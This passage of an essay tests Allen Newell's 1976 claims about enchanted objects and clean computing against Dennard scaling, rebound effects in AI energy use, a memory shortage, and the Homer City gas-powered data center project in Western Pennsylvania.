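| Caring streetlights | Sensors, but no directions | In some cities | Only indirectly | On the pole and on operators' servers |
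| Tax boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes, often for a fee | Largely on companies' servers |

Only the brakes work the way Newell described, with the program inside the thing it controls. His two ingredients, knowledge applied to action and miniaturization, are enough to explain the brakes, but the assistant and the online tax program also need a fast network. The network lets a designer keep the knowledge in a distant building and put little more than a microphone or a screen near the user. Newell knew about networks, since Carnegie Mellon was already on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but his account of enchantment doesn't include them.

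Where an object's program runs affects whom the object serves. The brakes on a 1971 Imperial responded to the driver's foot, and Chrysler could not alter them after the sale without getting hold of the car. A company that runs a program on its own servers can change it, charge for it or withdraw it at any time. Direct File disappeared for all its users at once, including those it had worked well for.

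Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox, made the best-known later forecast of this kind in a 1991 article on ubiquitous computing, meaning computing spread through everyday things and places. Weiser wanted machines that people would not notice. In a passage that Carbonell quotes from his web page, he describes computing that belongs to no personal device and is instead "in the woodwork everywhere". The woodwork sounds like Newell's nooks and crannies, but Newell's objects hold conversations and care about people, and nobody could fail to notice them. The phone disappointed both men's hopes in part. It is very much a personal device, and its owner notices it all day. (Weiser's group did build pocket-sized computers, so he was less far off than the quotation suggests.)

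Antilock brakes come closest to Weiser's ideal, but they also show a problem with it. People may need to understand a machine even if they rarely notice it. A driver can forget about antilock brakes for years and then has to use them correctly in a second or two. Sure-Brake clunked four times a second while operating, and, according to Hagerty, the owner's manual advised drivers to practice so that the noise would not alarm them in an emergency.

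A room that responds without being asked has to monitor the people in it. Carbonell describes EasyLiving, a Microsoft project of the late 1990s, in which cameras tracked everyone in the room so that sitting down on the sofa brought up a menu on the television. Such tracking may be acceptable at home, where the residents chose the cameras, but San Diego's pedestrians had no such choice.

Like Newell, Martha Larson, a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, draws on fairy tales, but she finds a different model in them. In *Talking to Extraordinary Objects* (2026), she argues that talking technology should stop imitating people, and that folktales offer plenty of objects that talk without seeming human. In a Norwegian tale, an axe chats with the hero, who then puts it in his bag, and nobody in the story treats it as a person.

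Larson also separates an object's skill with language from its intelligence. Ali Baba's cave opens for anyone who says the right words. A magic stick obeys only one fixed command, yet it can tell its owner from his enemies. A wishing ring in another tale understands ordinary speech but grants a wish its wearer never meant to make. A fluent assistant that guesses is more like the ring than the stick, because it handles language well but can still do the wrong thing.

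The golden harp from "Jack and the Beanstalk", Newell's symbol of the higher things of life, is the most awkward of these objects for him. Larson points out that when Jack steals the harp, it calls "Master! Master!" to the ogre. The harp is intelligent enough to know who owns it, and it puts Jack in danger by serving its owner.

Larson chose her tales as analogies for inspiration, and they can't show that people would be better off with less humanlike machines. They do suggest that people should be able to put a piece of technology in a corner and take it out only when they need it. That is easy with a tax program but impossible with a streetlight, because it belongs to the city and people have to walk under it to get home.

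## Does better computing cost the world less?

Newell's second half-fallacy is the belief that technology by its nature does too much harm. He took it from the political ecology of his day, which held that technology inevitably uses up precious resources, and he granted that there was evidence for it nearby. In the text that Carnegie Mellon University reprinted, he gives two examples from Western Pennsylvania. Strip mining for coal had spoiled the countryside, and loggers had cut the hillsides almost bare three times in forty years, damage he thought a dragon could hardly have exceeded.

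Newell then makes an exception for computing. He says that a buyer on any given date has to trade off speed, size and price, but a year later everything has improved, including energy use. He concludes that the better computing gets, "the less of our environment it consumes", and says that "deep technical reasons" make this necessary.

In support, Newell argues that nobody could get immense processing power by freezing the technology at its present cost and buying more of it. He was right. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, drew about 115 kilowatts and did at most 160 million arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 34 trillion a second on 0.7 kilowatts. Matching one H100 would take about 210,000 Cray-1s drawing 24 gigawatts, roughly the output of two dozen large nuclear reactors.

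But this shows only that people with immense computing power must have better technology. They could also buy more and more of it, so their total consumption could rise or fall. Newell draws a conclusion about what computing consumes as a whole from an argument about what each computation consumes.

### Why the good things moved together

Newell doesn't say what the deep technical reasons were. He probably had in mind something like the scaling rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had published two years earlier, in "Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions" (1974). The rule concerns transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Suppose that engineers shrink all of a transistor's dimensions by a factor *k* and lower its voltage by the same factor. Then:

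- Its area falls by *k*², so *k*² times as many transistors fit on the same chip.
- Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, falls by *k*, and so does the current through it.
- Its delay is proportional to capacitance times voltage divided by current. Each of these falls by *k*, so the delay falls by *k* as well.
- Its power is voltage times current, which falls by *k*².

Power and area fall by the same factor, so power per unit area stays constant. A chip can therefore hold more and faster transistors without getting hotter.

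From one generation of chips to the next, *k* was typically 1.4. The table compares the result of that step with what happens if engineers shrink the transistor and speed it up by a factor of 1.4 but cannot lower the voltage.

| After one step with *k* = 1.4 | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the same area | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Speed of each transistor | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
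| Energy each time it switches | 0.36 times | 0.71 times |
| Heat from the same area | unchanged | 2 times |

The middle column shows Newell's world without trade-offs, which lasted until about 2005, nearly thirty years after the talk. It ended because transistors leak a little current even when switched off. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt cut in the voltage at which a transistor switches on can increase this leakage as much as tenfold. By the early 2000s chips ran at little more than 1 volt, and cutting the voltage much further would have wasted too much power. The insulating layer inside each transistor had also become only a few atoms thick, so current leaked through that too.

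The right-hand column then began to apply. Intel canceled a planned 4-gigahertz processor in 2004, and chipmakers began putting several processors on one chip instead of making a single one ever faster. Smaller transistors and more specialized designs kept reducing the energy used per computation, but more speed now meant more heat. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of its April 2026 report, that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. By 2027, a rack of them the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

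Newell also called computing "clean", which was doubtful even while Dennard's rule held. In 1981 it emerged that solvents from a Fairchild chip factory in San Jose had leaked into the groundwater. Santa Clara County, the home of Silicon Valley, now has more Superfund sites (the federal list of the worst toxic waste sites) than any other American county.

### Ten times the efficiency, thirty times the use

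A company that answers 1 million queries a day at 3 watt-hours each uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a day. If its engineers made the system ten times as efficient and its customers then asked thirty times as many questions, it would answer 30 million queries a day at 0.3 watt-hours each and use 9,000 kilowatt-hours. The company's energy use would triple even though each query used a tenth as much energy as before.

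Economists call this a rebound effect if the greater efficiency caused the greater use. William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal because they made steam worth using in more places. In the example, the engineers' improvement saved energy if queries to the old system would have more than tripled anyway, since that system would then have used over 9,000 kilowatt-hours. If queries would have grown less than that, the improvement raised consumption.

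Some kinds of computing have limited potential for a rebound in use. A car needs only one antilock brake controller, however cheap and efficient controllers become, so Newell's claim holds up well for the brake controller, which fits his list best. The claim is much less secure for a general assistant in a data center, because people keep finding new work for it.

A simple text query uses very little electricity. Ritchie's 2025 summary, *How much electricity does AI consume?*, finds that published figures converge on about 0.3 watt-hours, so ten questions take about as much energy as running a microwave for ten seconds. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. It also calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 1% of data centers' electricity use.

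Yet data centers' total consumption rose by 17% in 2025, and that of AI-focused data centers by 50%. If everything in the AI-focused centers had become ten times as efficient, a 50% rise would mean fifteen times as much work. The large AI companies reported only three times as many active users, so on this rough reckoning each user accounted for about five times as much work as before. (It is rough because the centers also train new models, and not every task became ten times as efficient.)

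Heavier tasks are one reason. According to the IEA, making videos, reasoning at length and acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as generating simple text. At 200 times Ritchie's figure, one task would use 60 watt-hours, enough to charge a phone about four times. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, says that the projected growth in AI's energy use depends on these new uses. Text alone could hardly account for that growth, since data centers already use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

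These figures show efficiency and total use rising together, but they don't show how much of the rise in use was caused by efficiency, because companies were also spending heavily for other reasons, including competition with each other. The figures do rule out Newell's conclusion as it stands, because the world got much more computing in 2025 and that computing took more from the environment.

In Newell's favor, computing still uses a modest share of the world's electricity. Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). World consumption was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centers used about 1.7% of it. Phones, home computers and networks would add to computing's share, but it still would not be the main use of electricity.

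Data centers also accounted for about 8% of the growth in the world's electricity use that year, nearly five times their share of the total. In April, the IEA projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand. In November, the agency forecast that their carbon dioxide emissions would rise 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Their electricity would therefore become somewhat cleaner, but not fast enough to offset the growth in demand.

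### A shortage of memory

Newell's claim that computers are cheaper every year depends on a steady supply of parts. In April 2026, the IEA reported that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, had developed over the previous six months, and it expected the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Shortages normally push prices up, so memory may not be any cheaper next year.

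A defender of Newell could point out that memory has had shortages before, and that prices fell again once manufacturers built more factories. This may well happen again, and a year or two of high prices would not undo a many-millionfold fall over five decades.

The shortage brings back a kind of trade-off that Newell thought would vanish within a year. Manufacturers can use the same factories to make memory for data centers or for phones, so the data centers that now supply much of the intelligence draw on the same supply as the small devices he had in mind. The companies buying for data centers have more money. Large technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centers, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75% in 2026. Five of them now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production.

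### Homer City

Western Pennsylvania, where Newell saw the damage from coal, is again supplying energy for a new technology. The state's largest coal-fired power plant, in Homer City, about 50 miles east of Pittsburgh, closed in 2023. In April 2025 its owners announced a $10 billion plan to turn the site into a gas-powered data center campus (Fortune, 2025).

The power plant is now under construction. On 19 November 2026, WPXI's *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026) reported that the first two of seven gas turbines were in place. The state issued the final water discharge permit four days later, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's page about the site. The data centers are less certain. Amazon filed a preliminary plan for 36 of them in the fall, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Amazon Files Plans for 36 Data Centers at Homer City Gas Plant* (2026), and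 the county's review runs until 12 January 2027. In mid-November, opponents were still pursuing legal challenges to the plant's air permit.

The 4.4-gigawatt plant could generate about 39 terawatt-hours a year if it never stopped, or 8% of what the world's data centers used in 2025.

The new plant will emit less than half the carbon of the old coal units, according to EnergyTech's *Kiewit, GE Vernova Converting Pennsylvania Coal Plant to 4.5-GW Gas-Fired Electricity*. This is plausible for each kilowatt-hour, since burning gas releases less carbon than burning coal and modern turbines waste less heat. But the coal plant had a capacity of only 2 gigawatts, and half the carbon per kilowatt-hour from 2.2 times the capacity makes 1.1 times the total, if both plants run for the same share of the year. As with the queries, each unit is cleaner but there are more units. The coal plant has already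 closed, so compared with today, all of the new plant's emissions are additional.

Concerned Residents of Western PA's *What Is Happening in Homer City?* (2026), a fact sheet, collects estimates of the project's local effects, including 10.5 million tons of greenhouse gases and 13 to 22 premature deaths a year, and 250 new gas wells every five years to supply the plant. On the busiest days the plant would take up to 34 million gallons of water from Two Lick Creek, most of which would evaporate. Newell would have recognized these concerns, with gas wells in place of strip mines. The figures come from a group that opposes the project, the plant has not yet run, and the estimate of deaths comes from a model.

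In the project's favor, Axios' *Homer City plant will boost local power supply* (2026) notes that the plant will supply a strained regional grid as well as the campus, so not all of its pollution is due to computing. The developers are also reusing an old industrial site instead of clearing a new one.

### Watching over the environment

Newell's other answer to the political ecologists was that computers could help people manage everything else they use. Intelligence spread through the world could track environmental damage, including damage done by nature. Newell points out that antipollution laws in Pompeii would not have stopped Vesuvius. He imagined "magic informational dwarfs" that would keep accounts and prevent errors.

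The accounts now cover places where nobody could have kept them by hand. In "Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea" (2024), Fernando Paolo, David Kroodsma and colleagues trained neural networks to find ships in satellite images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. They compared the ships' locations with the positions vessels broadcast by radio, and found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Not all were fishing illegally, but governments will struggle to protect fish stocks from fleets they don't know about.

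Computers can find a fishing boat or detect strain in a bridge, but someone still has to stop the boat or repair the bridge. There is some evidence of AI reducing harm more directly. In 2023 Google and American Airlines reported on 70 test flights in which pilots used AI forecasts to avoid the air layers where planes leave contrails, the streaks of cloud that trap heat. Satellite images showed 54% fewer contrails than on comparable flights. The trial was small, and the flights that changed altitude burned about 2% more fuel, so there was a small tradeoff between avoiding contrails and saving fuel.

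There are only estimates of how AI could affect the energy system as a whole. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies and governments overcome the barriers to adopting them. That would be about 3% of the energy used by the world's final consumers, and several times what the IEA projects data centers will use. But the IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the whole saving. It expects energy policy and energy technology to matter more than either effect.
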